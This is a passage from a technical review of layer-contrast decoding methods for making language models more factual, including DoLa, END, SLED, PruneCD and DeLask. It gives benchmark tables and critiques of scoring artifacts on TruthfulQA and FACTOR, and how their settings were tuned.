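| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
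| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

With DoLa, only Llama 7B and Pythia improved substantially on TruthfulQA, and only Llama 7B improved by more than a point on FACTOR. Choosing the settings with the best results should have favoured DoLa, which makes the lack of improvement elsewhere more convincing.

Most of Qwen 2 72B's fall in MC2 from 63 to 46 came from using a filter threshold of 50%. At the usual 10%, MC2 was 60, though MC1 was slightly lower than at 50%. DoLa lowered MC1 by at least five points at every threshold, so it still made this model worse.

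For three models, the re-test's ordinary scores also differ between the appendix and the main results. The appendix gives Qwen 2 7B an ordinary MC1 of 35.5, which would turn DoLa's loss into a gain. But all three of its ordinary scores there are identical to its DoLa scores with the lower half of the layers, so they are probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, DoLa lowers MC2 by about two points in the appendix but leaves it unchanged in the main results. None of these discrepancies hides a gain as large as Llama 7B's.

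### The filter in multiple-choice tests

The filter that protects generated text can distort multiple-choice scores. At least the top token always passes during generation, but the answers in a multiple-choice test are fixed, so any of their tokens may fail. Chuang and colleagues give each failing token a score of −1,000, enough to outweigh every other difference between two answers. A true answer with one unexpected token can therefore lose to a false answer made of predictable ones.

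In the re-test, seven of the ten models had their best MC1 with the filter off. For Llama 7B, Da Silva and colleagues got an MC1 of 31.8, a corrected MC2 of 52.0 and an MC3 of 28.0 with the filter off, but 25.5, 44.1 and 19.3 with the usual 10% threshold. Chuang and colleagues report 31.9, 52.2 and 28.2 with softmax, which is close to the filter-off results, so their original multiple-choice runs probably had the filter off too, although their paper gives the threshold as 10%.

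The opposite setting works better on FACTOR. Llama 7B's accuracy was 58.5% with ordinary scoring, 58.8% with DoLa and no filter, and 62.5% with the 10% threshold. The model's gains on the two benchmarks therefore come from different versions of the method.

Pythia's results are a stronger reason to doubt that its higher TruthfulQA scores reflect better knowledge. With the filter off, its MC2 score on TruthfulQA rose by 15 points, but its accuracy on FACTOR fell to 28%, close to guessing. Its FACTOR accuracy was 51% with ordinary scoring and 46% with DoLa at the 10% threshold. The candidate layers differed between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

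### Do correct answers rise more than wrong ones?

Da Silva and colleagues argue that DoLa fails on newer models because its central assumption is wrong. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens across layers on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. If "Seattle" and "Olympia" both have probabilities near zero at an earlier layer, that layer is of little use for choosing between them.

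Suppose "Seattle" and "Olympia" both have a probability of 0.001 at the earlier layer, and 0.40 and 0.30 at the final layer. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 400 and 300, which gives "Seattle" 57% and "Olympia" 43%, the same proportion as in the final layer.

Several models' scores fit this account. With the filter off, DoLa changed each of the three TruthfulQA scores by less than 0.3 points for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. A nearly flat earlier distribution would have this effect, because dividing every token's probability by the same number changes nothing after normalisation. The selection rule also tends to pick layers with flat distributions, since these are very different from a confident final one.

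For the same three models, using all layers as candidates gave the same scores, to four decimal places, as using only the lower half, so the rule must have chosen a layer in the lower half almost every time. For Qwen 2 7B, whose scores DoLa lowered, using all layers gave the same scores as using only the upper half, so the problem with that model is unlikely to be a flat early layer.

DoLa depends on the ratio between a token's probabilities at two layers, so it can work even when both answers rise at the same point. If "Olympia" had started at 0.0005 in the last example, its ratio would be 600 and it would win by 60% to 40%. But the result would depend on a difference of 0.0005 in a layer where the logit lens may be inaccurate.

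Average curves can also hide differences within individual questions. TruthfulQA is a hard test for this assumption, because many of its false answers are popular myths that a model may recall in the same way as facts. The correct token might rise more often on ordinary factual questions. A more direct test would compare the ratios of the correct token and the token the model chose on questions the model gets wrong.

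It is also unclear why the first LLaMA model behaves differently. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a second stage of pretraining on better data, common in recent models, causes the late rise. But in OLMo the pattern was already present after 100 billion training tokens, long before that stage. They found no general link between the late rise and the number of layers, vocabulary size or other design features. In Gemma 2 9B, the top token had a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers, which fits neither the gradual rise described in DoLa nor a late jump.

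### Effects on uncertainty scores

Layer contrast also changes the probabilities that many error detectors use. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested several decoding methods on three models, computing each uncertainty score from the probabilities after decoding had modified them. It measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio, which compares the quality of the answers left after rejecting the most uncertain ones with the quality that perfect rejection would achieve. Higher values are better. The table gives the TriviaQA results for greedy decoding, then for DoLa.

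| TriviaQA | Llama-2 7B chat | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.13 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| Rejection ratio, using answer probability | 63.0 → 61.2 | 20.8 → 20.1 | 64.9 → 63.9 |
| Rejection ratio, using entropy | 49.1 → 49.2 | 20.3 → 18.4 | 53.8 → 52.0 |

DoLa reduced entropy by 41–62%, making the models appear much more certain, but the uncertainty scores became slightly worse at identifying poor answers in five of the six comparisons. The decline was sometimes larger on other tasks. On German-to-English translation with Llama-3, the rejection ratio based on answer probability fell from 59.6 to 50.3 when quality was measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation.

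In the worked example, the contrast raised the probability of "Olympia" from 30% in the final layer to 85% without any new evidence. Because of this extra confidence, an entropy threshold chosen for ordinary decoding would miss more errors with DoLa. A detector could avoid this by using the final layer's original probabilities, which DoLa has to compute anyway.

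## Later decoding methods that use changes across layers

DoLa compares the final layer with one earlier layer, which it uses for every candidate token. That earlier layer may suit one candidate but not another, its projected distribution may be almost flat, or the selection rule may pick a poor layer. Methods published since 2024 try to fix these problems. Most have large reported gains on open-ended TruthfulQA questions but small ones on ordinary factual questions. Some multiple-choice gains seem to come from how the answers were scored.

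### Following each token separately

Candidate tokens for the same position can gain probability at different layers. Suppose that over four successive layers "Olympia" has probabilities of 0.001, 0.005, 0.20 and 0.30, while "Seattle" has 0.001, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. Contrasting the last layer with the second gives "Olympia" 94%, but contrasting it with the third gives "Seattle" 64%.

END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding), which Wu and colleagues published in February 2025, avoids choosing a single layer. It takes a candidate's probability at each layer in a range $R$ of middle and upper layers, and divides by the total:

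$$q_l(v) = \frac{P^{(l)}(v)}{\sum_{i \in R} P^{(i)}(v)}, \qquad H(v) = -\sum_{l \in R} q_l(v)\,\log q_l(v)$$

$H(v)$ is the cross-layer entropy. It is low when most of the candidate's probability appears in only a few layers, as it does after a sudden rise. END then adjusts the final probability in the same way as Activation Decoding, but with this entropy:

$$P'(v) \propto e^{-\lambda H(v)}\,P^{(L)}(v)$$

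The equation printed in the paper lacks the minus sign in front of the sum. Without that sign, the rule rewards even probabilities and penalises sudden rises, the opposite of what the text describes. The table applies the corrected version to two tokens with $\lambda = 1$.

| | Probability at four layers | Cross-layer entropy | Adjusted weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.075 | 35% |
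| Second token | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.137 | 65% |

The second token wins despite its lower final probability. With the printed sign, the first would get 72%.

END is less sensitive than DoLa to the exact layer at which a token's probability rises, but it depends on $\lambda$. In the "Olympia" example, "Seattle" still scores slightly higher than "Olympia" at $\lambda = 1$, while "Olympia" scores higher at $\lambda = 2$. Entropy also ignores the order of the layers. A token whose probability falls from 0.25 to 0.001 has the same entropy as one whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.25, and only the falling token's low final probability keeps it from being chosen.

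END's plausibility filter also works differently. Wu and colleagues write that tokens below the threshold keep their original logits, while END multiplies the others by a factor of at most 1. Taken literally, this could rank a rejected token above an accepted one. With $\lambda = 3$, the top of the range they used for open-ended answers, an accepted token with a probability of 0.60 and an entropy of 1.39 drops to 0.009, while a rejected token with a probability of 0.05 is unchanged. A working implementation presumably excludes rejected tokens.

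### Wrong names rise sharply too

Wu and colleagues' analysis shows a limit of the signal. When LLaMA-2-7B was about to write "Sun", in the name of the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the upper layers, but so did the probabilities of the surnames Li, Ma, Lin and Chen. Low cross-layer entropy therefore marks tokens that depend on knowledge, whether or not they are correct. It may help a model choose a name over a generic word, but it is less useful for choosing between "Olympia" and "Seattle". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear definition of a "factual token".

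This preference could make answers more specific without making them more accurate. One question in TruthfulQA is what happens to a carp that swims up the waterfall on the Yellow River. With greedy decoding and with DoLa, the model declined to comment. With END, it answered that the drop in water pressure at the top would probably kill the fish. Wu and colleagues describe this answer as reasonable and truthful, but the explanation looks invented.

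### END's results

The table gives Wu and colleagues' open-ended TruthfulQA results, first for greedy decoding and then for END. The last column is Truth\*Info divided by Info.

| | Truth | Info | Truth\*Info | Refusals | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 80.5 → 94.1 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 20.3 → 5.5 | 49% → 65% |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 60.5 → 66.6 | 86.5 → 96.2 | 47.4 → 63.0 | 13.6 → 2.6 | 55% → 66% |
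| Llama-2 70B chat | 63.7 → 69.2 | 73.9 → 92.0 | 37.7 → 62.6 | 26.8 → 7.2 | 51% → 68% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 70.3 → 76.9 | 80.4 → 96.9 | 51.2 → 74.1 | 26.1 → 5.3 | 64% → 76% |
| Qwen-2 7B Instruct | 73.6 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 88.9 | 40.8 → 62.1 | 34.2 → 8.6 | 61% → 70% |

Qwen-2's Truth score fell by almost three points while its Info score rose by 22. Refusals usually count as true, so replacing them with answers that are right 70% of the time lowers Truth even if the model's informative answers are as accurate as before. Answering more questions at the old accuracy would produce about 63% of Qwen-2's gain in Truth\*Info, and 30–46% of the gain in the other models.

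The multiple-choice scores barely changed. MC1, MC2 and MC3 rose by 0.8 or 0.9 points for Llama-2 7B chat and by no more than 0.3 for the other four models. Wu and colleagues used a much weaker correction for multiple choice, with $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 3, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, they chose these settings by validation, which suggests a stronger correction would not have helped the model rank fixed answers.

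On short factual questions, following each token through the layers raised Llama-2 7B chat's exact match score from 44.4 to 46.9 on TriviaQA and from 21.8 to 24.0 on Natural Questions. Activation Decoding, which measures activation in the prompt, scored only slightly lower, at 46.4 and 23.0.

END also disrupted the open-ended output of an older model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model whose original predictions are reliable.

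### The FACTOR re-run

Wu and colleagues also compared the methods on all three subsets of FACTOR.

| Llama-2 7B chat | Expert answers | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 64.8 | 64.7 | 57.0 |
| DoLa | 47.9 | 61.7 | 56.6 |
| Activation Decoding | 58.5 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| END | 66.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

END was the only method that improved on greedy decoding in all three subsets, but only by about four, ten and seven items. The losses from the other methods were much larger. DoLa got about 40 fewer of the 236 expert items right than greedy decoding did, and Activation Decoding lost 13 points on news while gaining almost 4 on Wikipedia.

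Wu and colleagues suggest that long sentences contain many words that don't depend on factual knowledge, so a method that favours knowledge-dependent words can penalise a true sentence. They also argue that FACTOR often requires knowledge that the model lacks.

### Using all the earlier layers

DoLa also discards much of the information in the final layer's probabilities, because it ranks the tokens that pass its filter only by the ratio of their final-layer probability to their earlier-layer probability. *SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the final logits and moves them a limited distance towards a target distribution estimated from every earlier layer.

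The estimate starts from how training works. If $v$ is the correct next token, training pushes the logits in the direction $e_v - P^{(l)}$, where $e_v$ is 1 for $v$ and 0 for every other token. This raises the logit of $v$ and lowers the others, especially those with high probability. SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) looks for the token whose push best matches the actual change in logits between an earlier layer and the last:

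1. For each earlier layer $l$ and each of the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits, calculate the cosine similarity between $z^{(L)} - z^{(l)}$, the change in logits, and $e_v - P^{(l)}$.
2. Set negative values to zero and square the rest, which gives a match score $s_v^{(l)}$.
3. Add each token's match scores over all layers and divide by the total for all $k$ tokens. The result, $m_v$, is the token's share of the target.
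4. Adjust the final logits, and give every token outside the top $k$ a very low logit, such as −1,000.

The adjustment is

$$\tilde z_v = z_v - \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,(p_v - m_v)$$

where $p_v$ is the token's final probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. Suppose "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Spokane" have final logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and so probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. If their target shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then with $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both 1 the new logits are 1.63, 1.85 and 0.02. "Olympia" moves ahead, with 51% to 41% for "Seattle".

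The Google Research post *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes SLED as a weighted average of the layers' distributions. In its example, this leads a model to name Victoria as the capital of British Columbia instead of the better-known Vancouver. The description simplifies the method, because the target depends on how the logits change across layers, so a token can have a large share of the target even if its probability is low at every early layer.

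The method assumes that the change from an earlier layer to the last one points towards the truth. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 200 true statements from FACTOR and found that the final layer's predictions were closer to the actual text than any earlier layer's. But decoding methods are meant to correct the final layer when it is wrong. If the later layers raised "Seattle" more than "Olympia", the target would tend to favour "Seattle" as well.

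### SLED's results

The table gives three scores in each cell: ordinary decoding, DoLa and SLED.

| | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, Truth\*Info | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58.2, 62.5, 67.3 | 33.2, 32.6, 34.2 | 24.0, 32.3, 52.9 | 14.0, 14.7, 15.0 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.8, 56.7, 64.7 | 35.6, 33.4, 37.1 | 38.7, 45.8, 55.7 | 21.1, 21.0, 21.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 63.7, 57.1, 70.9 | 33.7, 29.3, 34.2 | 23.3, 30.1, 33.3 | 28.7, 18.9, 29.3 |
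| Llama-2 13B chat | 62.1, 58.1, 67.5 | 36.5, 34.5, 37.1 | 47.1, 51.2, 58.9 | 36.5, 34.6, 36.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 72.8, 61.9, 77.5 | 33.7, 26.9, 35.1 | 18.5, 32.1, 43.7 | 56.3, 43.4, 57.1 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 69.1, 58.3, 74.0 | 36.0, 31.6, 38.3 | 31.3, 39.9, 47.7 | 54.6, 49.1, 54.8 |

SLED's gains are largest on open-ended questions, and most of that improvement doesn't come from models answering more often. In the base 7B model, the share of informative answers that were true rose from 27% to 56%. On GSM8K's math problems, SLED never improved results by more than a point.

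Zhang and colleagues compared SLED with DoLa under conditions less favourable to DoLa than those its developers used. They let DoLa choose among all the earlier layers, although they found that it did better with only the lower half. On the reasoning tasks, they also left out the penalty on repeated words that DoLa's developers added. SLED still scored higher on StrategyQA with the base 13B model when each method used its best penalty, at 69.4% compared with 67.2% for DoLa. Without a penalty, the scores were 66.8% and 65.6%.

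SLED also raised FACTOR accuracy on Llama-3, Gemma and Mixtral models. On Gemma 7B, SLED raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.6%, while DoLa lowered it to 36.1%. Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 to cover Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models. The new abstract omits the earlier claim of improvements of up to 20%.

### Where SLED's multiple-choice gains come from

Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that much of SLED's gain on FACTOR doesn't come from the earlier layers. At a temperature of 1, $p_v$ and $m_v$ both lie between 0 and 1, so SLED can't change any of the top $k$ logits by more than $\alpha$, and the adjustment is negligible when $\alpha = 0.01$. Yet with this setting and $k = 20$, the base 7B model scored 66.5% on a subset of FACTOR, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding. The best score for any setting was 68%.

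Step 4, which gives tokens outside the top $k$ a logit of −1,000, is a more likely cause. The altered word in a false FACTOR sentence is often improbable in its context, and if it falls outside the top $k$, the penalty is large enough to rule out the whole sentence. DoLa's plausibility filter works similarly, and Da Silva and colleagues found that it accounted for nearly all of DoLa's gain on FACTOR with the original Llama 7B. Running SLED with the cutoff but without the adjustment would show how much the earlier layers contribute.

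The TruthfulQA baselines are also unusual. Zhang and colleagues report a baseline MC2 of 59.4 for the base Llama-2 7B, while Chen and colleagues and Da Silva and colleagues both report about 43. The higher figure is close to what unnormalised scoring gives this model, so the SLED baseline may have the same bias toward long answers. The Llama-3 8B baseline is similarly high, at 63.0 compared with 48.8 in Da Silva and colleagues' tests. If SLED's scores have this bias too, the comparison with the baseline is fair in one sense, but both numbers partly measure answer length.

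A similar problem may affect the one independent test of how SLED changes uncertainty scores. Hashimoto and colleagues tested how well answer probability identifies poor answers from Llama-2 7B chat. Averaged over their tasks, the prediction–rejection ratio was 21.0 with greedy decoding, 19.1 with DoLa and −19.7 with SLED. A negative ratio means that the score tends to reject good answers before poor ones.

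The average negative log-probability of SLED's answers on TriviaQA was −1,721. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a negative log-probability can't be below zero, and the software must have returned unnormalised scores. The entropy-based ratio was poor, at 2.9 compared with 17.9 for greedy decoding, but the same fault may have affected it. SLED's output scores therefore can't be used as probabilities unless the program normalises them first.

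### Fitting a trend across layers

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, question the assumption that the last layer is the most reliable. They use the trend across layers to extrapolate the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer, then contrast the result with a lower layer to adjust the final prediction. They choose the lower layer by the entropy of its predictions instead of its difference from the final layer, so a poor final prediction has less influence on the choice.

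DeLTa (Decoding by Logit Trajectory-based approach) fits a linear regression to each token's logits across the layers. He, Takase and colleagues (2025) report that it improves performance by up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

A straight line suits a token whose logit rises steadily, but Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both tend to jump suddenly at the same late layer. If a logit is 0 at three consecutive layers and 4 at the fourth, the best-fitting line reaches only 2.8 at the fourth layer. Regression may smooth out noise, but it also hides the sudden change that END is meant to detect.

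### When the early prediction is almost flat

PruneCD replaces the early prediction altogether. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured the distributions that DoLa selects in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts:

| | Average entropy | Tokens shared with the full model's top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |
| Earlier layer selected by DoLa | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Full pass with some layers removed | 2.27 | 15.50 |

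The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is 11.76. The selected layer's distribution is therefore almost uniform, which helps explain why DoLa has so little effect on many newer models after normalisation.

Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often picks the earliest available layer. They also cite research showing that the upper layers amplify preferences formed in lower layers. Directly reading an earlier layer misses this amplification.

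PruneCD runs the model a second time with a few middle layers skipped. The remaining layers, including the last ones, still process the state and sharpen its prediction. PruneCD then subtracts the weakened model's log-probabilities from the full model's:

$$F(v) = \log P_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \log P_{\text{pruned}}(v)$$

Suppose the full model gives "Seattle" 0.40 and "Olympia" 0.30, and the pruned model gives them 0.45 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 1$, "Olympia" gets 77%. A uniform comparison distribution would leave "Seattle" ahead. The method works when removing the layers lowers the true answer's probability more than the false answer's.

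Yu and colleagues find such layers by removing one layer at a time and measuring MC1 on a TruthfulQA validation set. They then skip the layers whose removal lowers the score most. Testing every combination of four layers out of 32 would take 35,960 runs. Testing layers individually takes at most 32, but it ignores how the removed layers interact. PruneCD trains no classifier, but it uses labelled examples and so falls under T1 in Huang's grading. It also does not project an intermediate state, because both distributions come from the end of a forward pass.

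### PruneCD compared with earlier methods

Yu and colleagues re-tested DoLa, Activation Decoding and END alongside PruneCD. Their Truth\*Info scores aren't comparable with those in the other papers, because they are the product of the Truth and Info percentages. The table therefore uses those percentages to give the minimum possible share of informative answers that were true. The actual share is close to this minimum if the judge rated nearly all uninformative answers as true.

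| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Truth | Info | Informative answers that were true, at least | MC1 | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 88.9 | 42.0 | 73% | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 69% | 38.7 | 67.3 |
| Activation Decoding | 83.7 | 54.3 | 70% | 36.3 | 67.4 |
| END | 86.7 | 47.7 | 72% | 40.0 | 67.1 |
| PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 92% | 42.8 | 67.5 |

All four methods made this model answer more often, but only PruneCD seems to have made its informative answers more accurate. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, the same minimum rose from 66% to 87%. END made large gains on Llama-2, but its Info score rose by less than 6 points on the 8B model and fell on the 3B model.

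PruneCD raised MC1 by 4.2, 5.1 and 0.8 points on the 8B, 3B and 1B models. Part of this improvement could come from the choice of layers, which Yu and colleagues selected using MC1. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, exact match rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the method recovered few extra facts on ordinary questions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points, which suggests that the contrast helps with more than factual recall.

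*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the second pass by changing what the model attends to. In Llama-2 7B, attention goes mostly to punctuation and the start-of-text marker in the first five layers, and shifts towards words that carry meaning in layers 5 to 16. The method suppresses attention to each kind of token at the corresponding depth, then contrasts the weakened prediction with the normal one. Asked which sport is most popular in Japan, the weakened model answered "Sumo" instead of "Baseball". This error is useful because subtracting the weakened prediction lowers the score of a plausible wrong answer, which subtracting a flat early-layer prediction would not do.

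### Weakening layers that reverse the prediction

Layer skipping changes the model's main pass without running a second one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) report that removing certain deep layers raised LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, and they argue from this that some deep layers introduce errors. Their method, DeLask, tries to identify these layers separately for each token.

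It applies the logit lens after each layer and calculates the change in probabilities, $\Delta^{(l)} = P^{(l)} - P^{(l-1)}$. The "driftance" of a layer is the cosine similarity between its change and the previous layer's:

$$c^{(l)} = \frac{\Delta^{(l)} \cdot \Delta^{(l-1)}}{\lVert \Delta^{(l)} \rVert\,\lVert \Delta^{(l-1)} \rVert}$$

A negative value means that the layer partly reverses the previous change. If "Olympia" goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, while "Seattle" goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the second change has a driftance of −1. DeLask flags layers with values below −0.15 and blends their states with the previous layer's:

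$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow a\,h^{(l)} + (1-a)\,h^{(l-1)}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta c^{(l)}}}$$

According to one sentence in the paper, a larger weight $a$ means more reliance on the earlier layer, but in the equation it means less. This inconsistency hardly matters with the chosen $\beta$ of 0.01, because $a$ is always between 0.497 and 0.500. DeLask therefore roughly halves the update from every flagged layer, however strong the reversal.

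The rule applies whether or not a reversal helps. If the model first moved towards "Seattle" and a later layer moved it back towards "Olympia", DeLask would halve the correction. Some apparent reversals may also come from logit lens errors, though Li and colleagues reduce this risk by starting at the middle layers.

The reported gains are small but consistent on LLaMA-3 8B:

| LLaMA-3 8B | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TriviaQA |
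|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 39.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 71.6 |
| DoLa | 38.4 | 56.4 | 65.1 | 54.5 | 70.8 |
| Activation Decoding | 35.5 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 70.5 |
| DeLask | 41.7 | 58.8 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 72.7 |

DoLa and Activation Decoding scored below ordinary decoding on all of these tests, consistent with other results on newer models. DeLask's own gains may be experimental noise. Changing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 alters the blending weight by less than 0.003, so the two settings are almost the same method. Yet MC2 dropped from 58.8 to 56.6, slightly below ordinary decoding. This 2.2-point drop is larger than the reported gain of 1.7 points.

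### Choosing the layer by attention

The most recent of these methods keeps DoLa's contrast and changes only how it picks the earlier layer. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, average each layer's attention over all its heads, which shows how much weight the layer gives to each preceding token. They then test three rules:

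- Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- Attention-Entropy-Max picks the layer that spreads its attention most evenly.
- Attention-Entropy-Min picks the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest tokens.

The first rule behaves much like DoLa. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, both selected layer 16, the lowest one allowed, more than 80% of the time. Attention-Entropy-Min selected various layers between 22 and 30. The table gives MC2 scores.

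| MC2 | Ordinary | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Entropy-Max | Entropy-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA 33B | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.5 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

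These gains conflict with Da Silva and colleagues' re-test, where DoLa raised Mistral 7B's normalised MC2 only from 48.1 to 48.2.

It is unclear whether Sakai and colleagues normalised their scores with softmax. Their equation includes it, but they say they follow DoLa's evaluation protocol, which omits it for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They call MC2 a "normalized score", but this probably refers to the separate step of dividing by the total for all the answer options. *CHAIR* (2025), which tests a trained classifier against DoLa, illustrates the difference by multiplying the classifier's scores by 300 before normalising them over the options. This factor changes MC2 but not MC1 or MC3.

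Comparing the scores doesn't settle the question either. Chuang and colleagues reported an MC2 of 52.2 for LLaMA-7B with softmax and 63.8 without it, while Sakai and colleagues reported 56.5, which matches neither. But the results for Mistral suggest that the gain has little to do with the content of the earlier layer. DoLa chose from the lower half of the layers and Attention-JSD from the upper half, yet their scores differ by only 0.1. The pattern is the same for LLaMA-3.1 8B. A scoring rule that favours long answers would explain this better than facts stored at a particular depth.

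The MC2 gains therefore aren't evidence against the 2025 re-test until someone reproduces them with scores known to be normalised. Even the comparisons between selection rules are uncertain, because without normalisation a layer can raise MC2 by favouring longer answers more strongly. This could affect the score of 62.8 for LLaMA-7B, the clearest advantage for an attention rule.

FACTOR gives a somewhat better comparison, since DoLa's developers left out softmax only for TruthfulQA. On news, Mistral 7B scored 75.9% with both ordinary decoding and DoLa, which agrees with the re-test. On Wikipedia, DoLa raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 64.6%, and the attention rules scored 64.4% or 64.5%. The attention rules had a clearer advantage on news with the two largest LLaMA models, scoring about 65% compared with 63.5% for DoLa. Every rule greatly reduced Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on news, from 67.7%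 to 46.5% with DoLa and to between 44.0% and 52.7% with the attention rules.

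## Choosing the layer and strength, and the cost of running the methods

Nearly every method described so far has settings, such as which layers to read and how strongly to adjust the probabilities. Researchers usually choose them by testing several options on examples with answers labelled right or wrong. The best settings differ between models and tasks, so a method that requires no training may still need labelled examples.

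### Layer ranges for DoLa

DoLa chooses a contrast layer for each token from a range of layers fixed in advance. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers of four LLaMA models into two to four ranges and tested each range on validation questions. The highest range did best on TruthfulQA for all four models, while the lowest did best on FACTOR and on GSM8K's math problems. They suggest that upper layers suit TruthfulQA because most words in its short answers convey the fact, whereas FACTOR's long sentences contain many ordinary words that don't need a contrast with upper layers.

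DoLa raised accuracy on StrategyQA using the layer range chosen on GSM8K, so a range can carry over between some tasks. But using the same range on TruthfulQA would mean contrasting with layers at the wrong end of the network.

A simpler version of DoLa uses the same contrast layer for every token. It needs 16 to 40 validation runs, compared with two to four for DoLa, and the best layer changes with the validation data. With LLaMA-7B, layer 10 did best on one random tenth of GSM8K's training questions and layer 2 on another. For the 65B model, layer 36 did best on one half of TruthfulQA and layer 72 on the other. The fixed layer still beat DoLa in seven of eight tests on FACTOR, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but DoLa did better on StrategyQA with all four models. Choosing a layer for each token may therefore do more to reduce validation runs than to improve accuracy.

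### Carrying settings from one dataset to another

Activation Decoding has two main settings: the layer that supplies the activation scores, and $\lambda$, the weight given to contextual entropy. For the 32-layer Llama-2 7B, Chen and colleagues give layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 and $\lambda$ values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as examples, for 12 combinations. Their full search must have been wider, because some of their chosen settings fall outside these ranges.

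They tuned the settings on each dataset separately, then repeated the tests with settings tuned on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA settings were layer 26 and $\lambda = 0.5$ for the 7B model, layer 34 and $\lambda = 0.8$ for the 13B model, and layer 70 and $\lambda = 1$ for the 70B model. The table gives the gain in exact match over greedy decoding, calculated from the preprint's scores. The first number in each cell is the gain with settings tuned on the same dataset, and the second is the gain with the TruthfulQA settings.

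| Gain in exact match | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.5, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.1 | 2.8, 2.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.4, 0.5 | 1.7, 1.6 |

On average, the 7B model lost two-thirds of its gain and the larger models lost 15–20%. The 70B model did slightly better on TriviaQA with the borrowed settings, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise.

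It is unclear which TruthfulQA score was used to choose these settings, because the paper's main text gives Truth\*Info and its appendix gives the multiple-choice task. This matters because tuning $\lambda$ on Truth\*Info could favour a strength that makes the model answer more often without making its answers more accurate.

### Calibration as hidden supervision

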